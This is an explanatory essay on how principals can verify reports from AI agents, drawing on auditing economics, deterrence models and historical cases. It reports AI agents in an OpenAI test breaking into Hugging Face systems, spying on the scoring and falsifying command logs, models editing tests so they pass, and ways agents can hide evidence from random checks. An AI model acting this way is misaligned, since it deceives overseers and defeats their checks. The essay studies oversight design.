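AI developers don't want to hand their models to outsiders, and evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations that protect both the model and the questions. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing (cofounded by Brundage, according to his *The Launch of AVERI*), tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then did the same.

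OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot that ran the model on unpublished questions inside protected hardware in Google's cloud. Google and the evaluators each had to approve what would run. The evaluators couldn't see the numbers that make up the model, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's answers. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the pilot and has received funding from Google, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well the pilot went.

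The method prevents the developer from learning the questions, much as the distributor's board hides which orders are tests. But it shows only how one model answered one set of questions. By itself, it doesn't prove that customers use the same version with the same settings, that the model would answer other questions equally well, or that the company follows its safety policies. Google also had to agree to the test, so double-blind evaluation doesn't settle who gets to appoint the evaluator.

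### Pledges and laws

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). These evaluators could see much more than outsiders who can only ask questions, but more access wouldn't necessarily make them more independent. Kalkar and colleagues describe disputes over whether evaluators may publish their findings, and say that companies are rushing to sign agreements with evaluators they chose themselves.

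New state laws regulate the checkers, but on Kalkar and colleagues' account they largely leave open who appoints and pays them:

- Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to have a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. The auditors must be qualified, but the account mentions no public body that would choose or pay them. Unless the law gives those jobs to someone else, they will fall to the developer.
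- California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets a state agency designate verification organizations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. No company has to hire one, so a developer that wants an evaluation can presumably choose and pay for it as before.
- California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration tells the state who is working as an auditor, but doesn't decide who appoints or pays one.

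Gujarat's experience is a reason to doubt that approval and registration are enough. Its old system had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one factory, and penalties for false reports, yet the auditors routinely reported dirty factories as clean.

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates, without making taxpayers cover the cost. They also think independent checks should cover companies that use AI, not just those that develop it. That would include the distributor, but the check would assess whether its AI system met certain requirements in a particular use, not whether 2,000 pallets were on the racks.

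### The case for letting the company choose

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick someone it trusts, and may then share secrets more readily. It can also pick someone who already understands its systems, and sign a contract within days instead of waiting for an agency to choose. These advantages are larger for an AI developer than for a textile factory, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and a new model may be only weeks from release.

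Competition might reward honesty if customers and investors value a respected auditor's approval. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even under Gujarat's old rules. They also think reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with only a few large firms, but point to recent American history as evidence that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

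A law or contract can require a company to open its files regardless of who pays the auditor, which weakens the argument about access. Developers that controlled the terms have often not been fully open. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restricted evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice.

Expertise is a better reason for caution about random assignment, since a randomly chosen auditor could need months to learn the business. An appointing body could reduce this problem by choosing from a short list of qualified firms, and could save time by preparing the list before anyone needs an audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year where learning a client's books is costly.

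The Gujarat rules would probably work better for counting pallets than for judging whether an AI developer's safety practices are adequate. Gujarat's rechecks worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same method, and there is no equally standard way to measure safety practices. Two honest auditors might disagree, and paying auditors to match a second opinion could encourage them to guess what the second auditor would say.

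### An auditor for the distributor

The distributor's board should choose the auditor itself and fix her fee before she starts. The money will come from the company, but the agents shouldn't be able to withhold it. If the bookkeeping agent pays the auditor's invoices, it could delay payment after an unwelcome finding. The buying agent could also offer her firm other work. The board can prevent both by paying her from an account the agents can't use and barring her firm from other contracts with the company.

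A second accountant could then recount 12 of the 60 pallets in the auditor's sample, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. The colleges typically repeated a reading about ten days later, but by then many pallets may have left the warehouse, so the second accountant should recount them on the same day as the auditor, without the auditor knowing in advance which 12 she will choose.

The board may itself want a flattering report if it is about to sell the company or apply for a loan. In that case the buyer or lender should appoint the auditor. A regulator responsible for many AI-run companies could copy Gujarat's rules more directly by collecting a fixed fee from each company, assigning auditors at random and rechecking part of their work.

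## How often should a principal check, and what must follow a false report?

Even a trustworthy auditor charges for every visit, so the board has to decide which reports she should check. Economists call this problem costly state verification. The reporter already knows the true state of affairs, but the principal must pay someone to find it out.

Robert Townsend introduced the problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), and Douglas Gale and Martin Hellwig developed it in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985). In their model, an investor finances a project, only the borrower sees what it earns, and the investor can pay to check the borrower's report. The best contract is an ordinary loan, with the check in place of bankruptcy. Suppose the investor puts in $1 million and an accountant costs $50,000. If unchecked reports led to different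 payments, the borrower would always choose the report with the lowest payment, so they must all lead to the same payment, say $1.1 million. A borrower who earned $1.5 million pays this and keeps the rest, and the investor has no reason to check the exact earnings. If the borrower reports only $800,000, the investor sends the accountant and takes everything the accountant finds. Taking everything in bad years lets the investor charge a lower fixed payment, which the borrower can afford more often, so the investor pays for fewer checks.

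Under this contract, the lender checks only bad news because the borrower gains by understating his earnings. The distributor's agents may have the opposite motive if their targets reward high profits, in which case the board should concentrate on checking good news. In both cases, the principal checks the reports that would benefit the reporter if they were false.

Gale and Hellwig's model also covers only one period. Over several years, a company could make its fixed payments with newly borrowed money, as in a Ponzi scheme, so a payment that arrives on time doesn't prove that the company earned the money.

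A loan of this kind leads to a check on every low report. *Samurai Accountant* (Kim Border and Joel Sobel, 1987) and *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, 1989) showed that random checks can do better. A borrower with a lot to lose may stay honest even if the accountant checks only one low report in four, chosen at random, which cuts the average cost of checking per low report from $50,000 to $12,500.

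### The deterrence condition

Suppose a false report brings an agent a gain of G if nobody discovers it. The board checks the report with probability a, the audit probability, and a check finds the falsehood with probability d. An agent that is found out loses the gain and also suffers a penalty of F. On average, lying brings:

(1 − a × d) × G − a × d × F

If an honest report brings nothing extra, lying doesn't pay as long as:

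a ≥ G ÷ (d × (G + F))

For a gain of $100,000 and a penalty of $400,000, the chance of discovery, a × d, must be at least 20%. If a check finds the falsehood 80% of the time, the board has to check 25% of reports. If a check finds it only 20% of the time, the board has to check every report. At 10%, even that isn't enough, and the board would have to raise the penalty to $900,000.

One good check can therefore replace several poor ones. If counting the pallets has an 80% chance of exposing a lie and rereading the agents' files has a 20% chance, one count deters lying as much as four file reviews do.

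The condition also implies that a board must do more than correct false figures and take back the bonus. With no further penalty, F is zero and the audit probability must be at least 1 ÷ d. The board can meet that requirement only by checking every report and catching every lie. Otherwise, an agent with no results to report for the month has nothing to lose by inventing some.

### A checker with nothing to find

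Suppose the board checks 25% of reports and the agents stop lying. After the accountant finds no false reports for months, the board may decide her visits waste money. But if it cancels them, the agents will again have an incentive to lie. Game theorists study this commitment problem in inspection games, where one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse such a game between an AI that solves problems and an AI that audits it. Neither player can settle on a single action, so in equilibrium each randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

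At the distributor, say a check costs $2,000 and discovering a false report is worth $50,000 to the board. With d at 80%, a check breaks even when 5% of reports are false, since 5% × 80% × $50,000 is $2,000. In equilibrium, agents falsify 5% of reports and the board checks 25%. If the board doubles the penalty to $800,000, it needs to check only about 14%, which saves it money. But the share of false reports stays at 5%, because it depends on what a check costs the board and what a discovery is worth to it, not on the penalty.

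The board can avoid this result by committing itself to checking. It could sign a yearly contract for a fixed number of counts, pay in advance and let an outsider pick the dates at random. It could also plant a few errors and pay the accountant for each one she finds, so that she has a reason to look carefully even when the agents are honest.

Agarwal and colleagues instead had a program adjust the rewards of both AI systems throughout training. In coding tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced plausible but wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative. When they trained the solver without an auditor, it ended up declining to answer almost every time. A board that punishes false reports harshly could similarly end up with agents that avoid reporting any figure they might get wrong.

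### Roads in Java

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tests the effect of more frequent audits in over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The team also built short test roads to learn how much material disappears during honest construction. Olken then compared each village's reported spending with what its road should have cost.

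Raising the audit probability to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of the cost, so most of the missing money was still missing. The deterrence condition suggests a reason. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely proved theft, and even a certain audit has a limited effect if it is unlikely to prove anything. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced one abuse with another that the auditors were less likely to punish.

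Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The average effect was small. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers can notice themselves, but had little effect on missing materials, since few villagers can tell how much gravel is under a road.

### Many reporters and few checkers

A regulator that oversees many AI-run companies has to divide its checks among them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal who pays people according to what they report about themselves. One of its examples is an American welfare programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

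Suppose companies can claim a subsidy of $10,000 or, if they qualify, $20,000. A company that falsely claims the larger amount loses $40,000 if the regulator checks it. Lying brings an extra $10,000, so it becomes unprofitable once the regulator checks more than a quarter of the larger claims. In an example with these proportions, Das and colleagues find that everyone lies when the checking rate is below this threshold and nobody does when it is above. Crossing the threshold raises the principal's benefit from 0.25 to almost 1.9 units per person. A regulator that checks 24% of the larger claims therefore does nearly all the checks it needs but deters nobody. Checking the smaller claims is useless, because no company gains by making one falsely.

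The same limited budget for checks can sustain either universal honesty or universal lying. Say there are 1,000 companies, half of which qualify for the larger subsidy, and the regulator can afford 200 checks. If every company is honest, the regulator receives 500 larger claims and can check 40% of them, which is enough to keep everyone honest. If all 1,000 claim the larger amount, it can check only 20%, and lying is profitable for everyone. Das and colleagues design their policies for the worst case, which here requires more than 250 checks. That seems wise if the companies run on copies of one model, since the copies might all start lying at once.

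Software that flags suspicious reports doesn't remove the limit if people have to investigate the flags. Suppose 100 of the distributor's 10,000 orders are false and the accountant can investigate 150 flags a month. One program flags 80 of the false orders and 1% of the genuine ones, for a total of 179. If she investigates 150 of these at random, she will find about 67 false orders. A more sensitive program flags 95 of the false orders but also 5% of the genuine ones, for a total of 590. If she again investigates 150 at random, she will find only about 24 false orders.

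Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, conclude from a mathematical model that the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when human reviewers are scarce. In their model, a firm that is caught can pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. AI monitoring can stop this, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, the regulator may catch more violations without reducing the total harm, because the firm keeps redesigning them. If the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest even more. An agent that rewords its false invoices after every discovery could put the distributor's accountant in the same position as the regulator.

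### Agents that hide the evidence

The deterrence condition treats d as fixed, but a dishonest agent can try to reduce it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when rare random checks still work against such an agent. They find three requirements:

- Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent must not be able to learn in advance whether a check is coming.
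- The penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the reward.

The first requirement matters most, because no penalty can make up for missing evidence. If an agent can spend $10,000 to erase all traces of a $100,000 fraud, it keeps $90,000 however often the board checks and however large the penalty. Erasing the traces may even cost the agent nothing, since it can use the company's own computers. The board's best protection is to keep records where the agents can't reach them.

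The second requirement limits how rare the checks can be. Suppose the agent can spend $20,000 to find out whether the board will check this month's report, and lies only if it won't. The agent then gains (1 − a) × $100,000 − $20,000 on average, which is positive unless the board checks at least 80% of reports. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent never lies when a check is coming. If the draw takes place after the agent has submitted the report, the agent can't learn the result in advance, and the 25% rate is enough again.

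When a principal checks more often, fewer agents lie, but those that still do put more effort into hiding it, so the chance of catching each of them can fall. A board that doubles its checks and finds fewer false reports therefore can't be sure how much of the drop is due to more honest reporting.

Gans and Holden use these requirements to explain an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to exploit certain weaknesses and hand in answer codes as proof, but many got the codes by unauthorized means. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how agents had obtained the codes, but a public description of the test led these agents to expect such a check. They then attacked other systems, largely to learn how the scoring worked, and some found ways to falsify a log of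 their commands.

Evidence of the main violation survived, so the first requirement was met, but the other two were not. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and giving up earned nothing, so cheating was never worse than stopping. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which made it worth spying on.

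### Rewards for honesty and admission

Gans and Holden suggest giving agents credit for stopping when they can't do a task honestly. At the distributor, an agent that admits it couldn't arrange a scan might receive $50,000 in credit, half of what a successful false claim would bring. Lying would then bring only $50,000 more than admitting failure, so the required audit probability falls from 25% to 12.5%.

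An agent might exploit this by claiming that it couldn't do work it could easily have done. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study incentives for AI agents whose abilities and preferences are unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The board should therefore pay more for a verified scan than for an admission of failure, so that an able agent has a reason to do the work.

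In Mookherjee and Png's theory, the principal should also reward people when a check confirms their report. *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2024) tested such rewards on people in an online experiment. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment, but small rewards had no effect or backfired.

Leniency after a lie is harder to design, because forgiving agents who confess encourages confessions but also lowers the expected penalty for the first lie. Gans and Holden find that a penalty that grows as the lie continues can solve this problem if the agent can't easily continue it without leaving evidence. For example, a board could set the penalty at $400,000 for a false figure that the agent corrects before the next report, and much higher for one that it repeats.

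The board should decide all this before the first check, including how it will treat honest mistakes. If the board penalizes an innocent miscount as heavily as an invented warehouse, an agent that discovers its own mistake has a reason to hide it.

### What is a penalty to an AI agent?

The agents at the distributor have no money to lose, so the $400,000 has to stand for something that changes what they do. Developers can train a model to make some of its behaviour less likely. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes it more likely to do it. On this definition, an agent can have an incentive without fearing anything. But the distributor's board probably can't retrain a model that it rents, and a dismissal or fine that isn't used in training may have no effect on the model's later behaviour.

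*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that training can't teach an AI to follow a rule regardless of the gain from breaking it. The agent weighs that gain against a training penalty that applies only if someone notices, so a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. A penalty that deters an agent from inventing one pallet may not deter it from inventing a warehouse. This argument doesn't refute the deterrence condition, which also multiplies the penalty by the chance of discovery. But it means that the board has to know how much the agent values the gain, and Bergemann and colleagues assume that nobody does.

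A penalty can also teach an agent to hide its misconduct. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares incidents of AI misconduct, finds none in which an AI held back because it expected punishment, but it does find evidence that penalties can change how AI systems misbehave. For example, Anthropic reported that letting grading influence a model's written reasoning had made that model much harder to monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a penalty and responded by trying to defeat the check. *Deviant Machines* therefore suggests keeping the behaviour that developers penalize separate from the signals they use for monitoring.

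Telling agents that their work will be checked may do little to stop them from cheating. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by ignoring the specification. In half of the 600 attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65 to 86% of their attempts, and the warning's effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

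Adding a sentence to the instructions that gave the specification priority over a contradictory test worked much better. None of seven models then cheated in 280 attempts, although 80 of these were by the Claude models, which hadn't cheated before either. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions, since the agents had also been told to pass every test. The warning didn't mention a penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence about deterrence. But it is a good reason to tell the distributor's agents explicitly that an accurate report takes priority over a profit target. This takes almost no effort, though nobody knows whether it would stop an agent that already understands the rule and gains by breaking it.

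Penalties can still influence the people and companies behind the agents. If the board required the agents' supplier to pay for every false report, the supplier would have a reason to train them better. It would also have a reason to dispute the findings, so it shouldn't control the evidence.

### If penalties don't work

If no penalty changes how often the agents misreport, rare checks cannot keep the other reports honest, and a check is worth only what it finds. If a check costs $2,000 and has an 80% chance of catching a false report, and catching one is worth $50,000 to the board, checking again breaks even when 5% of reports are false. If 10% are false, the board should check every report. If 2% are false, it should check only those where more money is at stake or a falsehood is more likely, plus a small random sample to see whether the rate has changed.

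Reports of bad news then need checking too, because an honest error can understate the stock as easily as overstate it, and an agent that ignores incentives has no reason to lie only in its own favour.

The board can also use tests to decide which agents to employ. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a principal can expose or discipline an AI by hiding whether a task is real or a test. Suppose an agent must pass nine tests before it receives the real task, can't tell the tests from the real task, and doesn't remember earlier tests. If it cheats with the same probability x each time, and the tests always detect cheating, the chance that it passes all nine and then cheats on the real task is (1 − x)^9 × x, which is at most about 4% for any x. The only penalty the board needs is to refuse the job to an agent that fails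 a test. The protection disappears if the agent can recognize the real task.

When a check exposes a false report, the board can take away the agent's access to the ledger and recheck its earlier reports. It should also check reports by other copies of the same model, since they may have made the same false claim for the same reason. Replacing the agent with another copy under a new name does not fix the problem.

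## When has an organization's reporting become unverifiable, and how would anyone know?

A report is practically unverifiable when no check that the principal can pay for and finish in time would give a different result if the report were false. No audit rate or penalty will then deter an agent from lying, because the checks can never expose a false report.

By Bayes' rule, every such check multiplies the board's odds by about 1. Weak checks can still add up if they are independent. Ten independent checks that each multiply the odds by 1.2 together multiply them by about 6, which raises a board's odds from 9 to 1 to about 56 to 1. But ten checks that all rely on the same file from the agents may raise the odds no more than one of them would.

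Whether a report is verifiable also depends on who is checking and what they are looking for. The bank can verify the distributor's $5 million in seconds, but the board can't if the bank won't talk to it. An inspector can detect a 5% shortage of pallets with 59 checks but needs about 1,900 to find one particular missing pallet. The board should therefore consider separately whether it can check each important figure. The company's reporting as a whole has become unverifiable when the board can't check the figures behind its main decisions.

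### How a board loses the ability to check

The distributor's agents could become the only source of information about the company if they replaced the outside warehouse operator with one they ran themselves, automated the forklifts, and handled all contact with suppliers. The stock list, the receipts and the suppliers' letters would then agree whether or not the pallets existed.

Checking can also cost more than the board has. Say the distributor starts selling custom software, and an expert charges $5,000 to judge whether one project is finished. Checking 59 projects would cost $295,000. With a budget of $100,000, the board can check 20, which gives it a 95% chance of finding a false claim only if at least 14% of the claims are false. A tight budget therefore usually makes small misstatements harder to detect, but the board can still catch larger ones.

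If no outsider understands the software well enough to recognize a fault, a bigger budget won't help, because an expert the board hires to read everything would approve the program even if it were faulty.

Sometimes no one can check a report until after people have relied on it. If the agents sell ten-year warranties and report that $1 million will cover the repairs, the repair bills will eventually show whether they were right. By then, the board may have paid out the supposed profits as dividends.

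### How auditors say that they can't tell

Auditors have a formal way to report that they lack the evidence to judge a company's accounts. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, they can't give a clean opinion if they find a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to readers) or can't get enough evidence to conclude that there is none. IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, kept both rules in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

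The type of opinion depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it affects the accounts as a whole:

| | Limited problem | Pervasive problem |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors found a material misstatement | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for this part | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
| Auditors couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound except for possible errors in this part | Disclaimer of opinion: the auditors give no opinion |

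If a flood kept the auditor out of one of the distributor's four warehouses, she might give a qualified opinion. If the agents wrote all the stock records and wouldn't let her into any warehouse, she would probably have to disclaim an opinion. A disclaimer doesn't accuse the company of anything. New Zealand's version of the standard, from XRB, the country's accounting standard-setter, distinguishes accounts that "are" materially misstated from those that "may be", and a disclaimer applies to the second kind.

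The rule helps only if auditors realize that their evidence is inadequate. Wirecard's auditor, for example, approved its accounts for years before refusing to do so in 2020. An organization that forges evidence well may get a clean opinion even when its reports are unverifiable.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China and move its farmers into communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) argues that false harvest reports worsened the famine that followed, which killed between 16 and 30 million people.

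Local officials competed to report record harvests. The highest reported rice yield was about 24 tonnes a hectare in July 1958 and about 450 by September. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their grain output that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). The Communist Party announced a national harvest of 375 million tonnes, about twice that of 1957, according to Bevin Alexander's *The Great Famine*. An EBSCO reference article puts actual production at about 200 million tonnes.

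The central government had no systematic way to check these reports. It had closed the private grain markets, so prices couldn't reveal a shortage. It controlled the press, which was full of stories of miraculous harvests. When leaders toured the countryside, local officials usually staged what they saw. Alexander adds that the campaign had effectively dismantled the statistical service and independent local monitoring. Officials who urged caution risked losing their posts.

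The government believed it had too much grain, so in 1959 it reduced the area sown with grain by about 10%. It also exported a record 4.16 million tonnes that year. Nationwide relief began only in early 1961, by which time more than 15 million people had died.

Fan and colleagues compared two decisions about grain to find out who knew about the famine. The central government in Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were selling more grain back, so their officials apparently knew. Beijing did not start taking less from those provinces until 1961, which suggests that the central government did not know.

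But Beijing's decisions are only indirect evidence of what it knew. It could have known about the famine and put cities and factories first. Or, as Meng et al. (2015) argue in *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, rigid quotas may have prevented the government from adjusting when harvests fell. Li and Yang (2005) also attribute 61% of the fall in output to policies that moved resources out of farming and took too much grain from peasants, so false reports weren't the only cause.

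Anyone with a scale and access to the field could have refuted the most extreme reports, such as a yield of 450 tonnes a hectare, but the government had silenced the people who might have done so. An exaggeration of 13%, like Jilin's, would have been far harder to detect without independent statistics. By closing the markets and punishing sceptics, the government made its own officials' reports much harder to verify.

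### Recalculating Soviet growth

Outsiders had more success checking the Soviet Union's output figures. Official statistics put national income in 1987 at 10.8 times its 1950 level. The CIA estimated 5.8 times, according to *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison 2002). The two figures are based on different definitions of national income, but economists also had good reasons to distrust the official figure.

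Soviet planners used production statistics both to set targets and to judge whether managers had met them, which gave managers a reason to distort the numbers. A factory could report higher output without making up any goods, for example by slightly changing a lathe and listing it as a new product at a higher price.

Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist, spent years recalculating the country's growth by several independent methods. In 1987 he and the journalist Vasily Selyunin criticized the official statistics in "The Crafty Figure", an article in the literary magazine *Novy Mir*. Khanin estimated that growth averaged 3.8% a year from 1950 to 1987, the same as the CIA's estimate.

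He could do this partly because some of the government's data were more reliable than the rest. An interview in The Russian Reader's *Russia's Economic Performance* explains that Soviet figures in tonnes and units were more or less reliable because planners needed them, while figures in roubles were distorted. The distributor's loading instructions might be more accurate than its sales report, because lorry drivers need to know what they are actually delivering. But software agents could easily keep one set of figures for running the company and another for the board.

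The CIA also had to work largely from Soviet sources. It built its own national accounts from statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. The agreement between its long-run growth estimate and Khanin's is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent estimates would be. The two also disagreed about the early 1980s, when the official growth rate was about 3.5%. The CIA estimated growth at below 2%, and Khanin at below 1%.

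Estimates of the size of the Soviet economy varied even more. In the late 1980s, they put income per person anywhere from 12% to 57% of the American level. Harrison thinks debate couldn't resolve most of these differences, because experts made different allowances for poor quality and empty shops. Experts could therefore roughly verify long-run growth but not the level of income. Harrison also criticizes a tendency to believe an estimate just because it was low. When people can't check a figure, the most pessimistic alternative may seem the most honest, even if less evidence supports it.

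### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what OpenAI gave them and what they couldn't check.

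OpenAI gave the reviewers over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The reviewers questioned nine OpenAI researchers. When they pointed out that the first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

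OpenAI still controlled the evidence. It chose the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse training data.

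To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. The test couldn't detect messages that agents had sent elsewhere, although other searches suggested there were few.

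Some of the records were false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery might be undetectable. OpenAI also copied the message board only after its agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages much, but can't rule it out.

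There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The model overlooked a large amount of data when it drew one chart, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR noticed no deliberate lies but doubts it would have caught them.

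The main finding, that hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, is well supported. Without such an attack, the messages would have looked very different unless OpenAI had fabricated them, and the company had little to gain from inventing evidence against itself. But a claim that no agent had erased its tracks would be close to unverifiable, because the surviving records could look the same whether or not any agent had done so.

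### When every measurement looks good

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that a whole society could gradually lose touch with the truth in a similar way. AI systems get better at achieving whatever people can measure. At first this is useful, since fewer reported crimes usually means fewer crimes. But for a more capable system, the easiest way to lower the number may be to discourage people from reporting crimes. Christiano expects people to respond with better measures, which even more capable systems will eventually defeat too. Reported profits and satisfaction could keep rising as life gets worse, and there might never be a clear moment when everyone realizes it.

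The essay describes a possible future and doesn't estimate how fast any of this would happen. Some failures, such as empty shops, would also be hard to hide. Christiano's argument is strongest for harms that people can't easily see, such as a bank's finances slowly weakening.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a smaller example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch the vault through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the owners will still see a diamond.

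The AI may know that the diamond is gone, so the owners try to train it to answer questions honestly by rewarding correct answers in cases they can check. An AI that reports what it knows will be rewarded every time, but so will one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong and the owners don't realize it, and in those cases the owners will reward the wrong answer.

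More cameras make the theft harder to hide, but a capable enough AI might help someone fool all of them. The three researchers wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so their example shows how training could fail but not how often it would. The distributor's board has an easier problem because it can send someone into the warehouse, while a person can't inspect a million lines of software so easily.

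### Will checking become scarcer or cheaper?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human checking will become the main limit on how much people can gain from AI. In the paper's model, automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies may hand these tasks to AI anyway, because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

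Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of competent checkers. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over, and experts record their knowledge in data that can train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI to make up for the shortage creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

These conclusions assume that checking will remain limited by human time. That could change, because AI can also reduce the human time that checking takes. Software can already compare every payment with the bank's records. METR says its investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. But it also says that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes, so the faster check was also less reliable.

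Which view is right probably depends on what the verifier is checking. Counting a pallet takes the same time however capable the agent that wrote the stock list, but a program written by a more capable agent can take much longer to judge.

The volume of business also affects how many checks are needed. An inspector needs 60 selections to detect a $1 million overstatement in $20 million of stock. If the stock grows to $200 million, she can still detect a 5% overstatement with 60 selections, but that is now $10 million. She needs 600 to detect $1 million. If AI lets companies do ten times as much business, a principal who worries about losses of a fixed size will need ten times as many checks.

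### Warning signs at the distributor

A board is unlikely to lose all its checks at once, so it can watch for a decline. One measure is the verified share, the fraction of reported value or activity that someone has matched to independent evidence. The distributor reports $5 million in cash and $20 million in stock. If the bank confirms the cash and the outside warehouse company's records match the stock, the verified share is 100%. If the agents move $5 million of stock to a warehouse they run themselves, it falls to 80%. If they take over all four warehouses, it falls to 20%.

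Catalini and colleagues use the similar term "verifiable share" for the part of AI work that people can afford to check. The verified share counts only what someone has actually checked, so it can also fall because the board has become careless. It doesn't reveal debts that the agents left out of the report. It also gives little credit to random samples, since 60 pallets are only 3% of the stock even though they can be good evidence about the rest. The board should therefore look at it alongside other signs:

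| What to track | Example of a decline | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Verified share | From 100% to 80% | It falls by 10 points in three months |
| Time to trace a random line of the report to outside evidence | From two hours to three days | Tracing takes longer than the board has before it must act |
| Planted errors that the checker finds | From 40 out of 50 to 30 | The rate stays low for two months |
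| Unexplained differences between the books and outside records | From $20,000 to $300,000 | They exceed 1% of the stock's value |
| Outside sources that answer the board directly | From 12 to 7 | A major figure loses its last source |

These thresholds are untested guesses. Nobody has followed enough AI-run companies to know which signs appear before their reports become unverifiable, or how often those signs are false alarms. A fall from 40 planted errors to 30, for instance, could be bad luck, though a change that large would happen by chance only about 3 times in 100. Tracing may also take longer simply because the company has changed its software.

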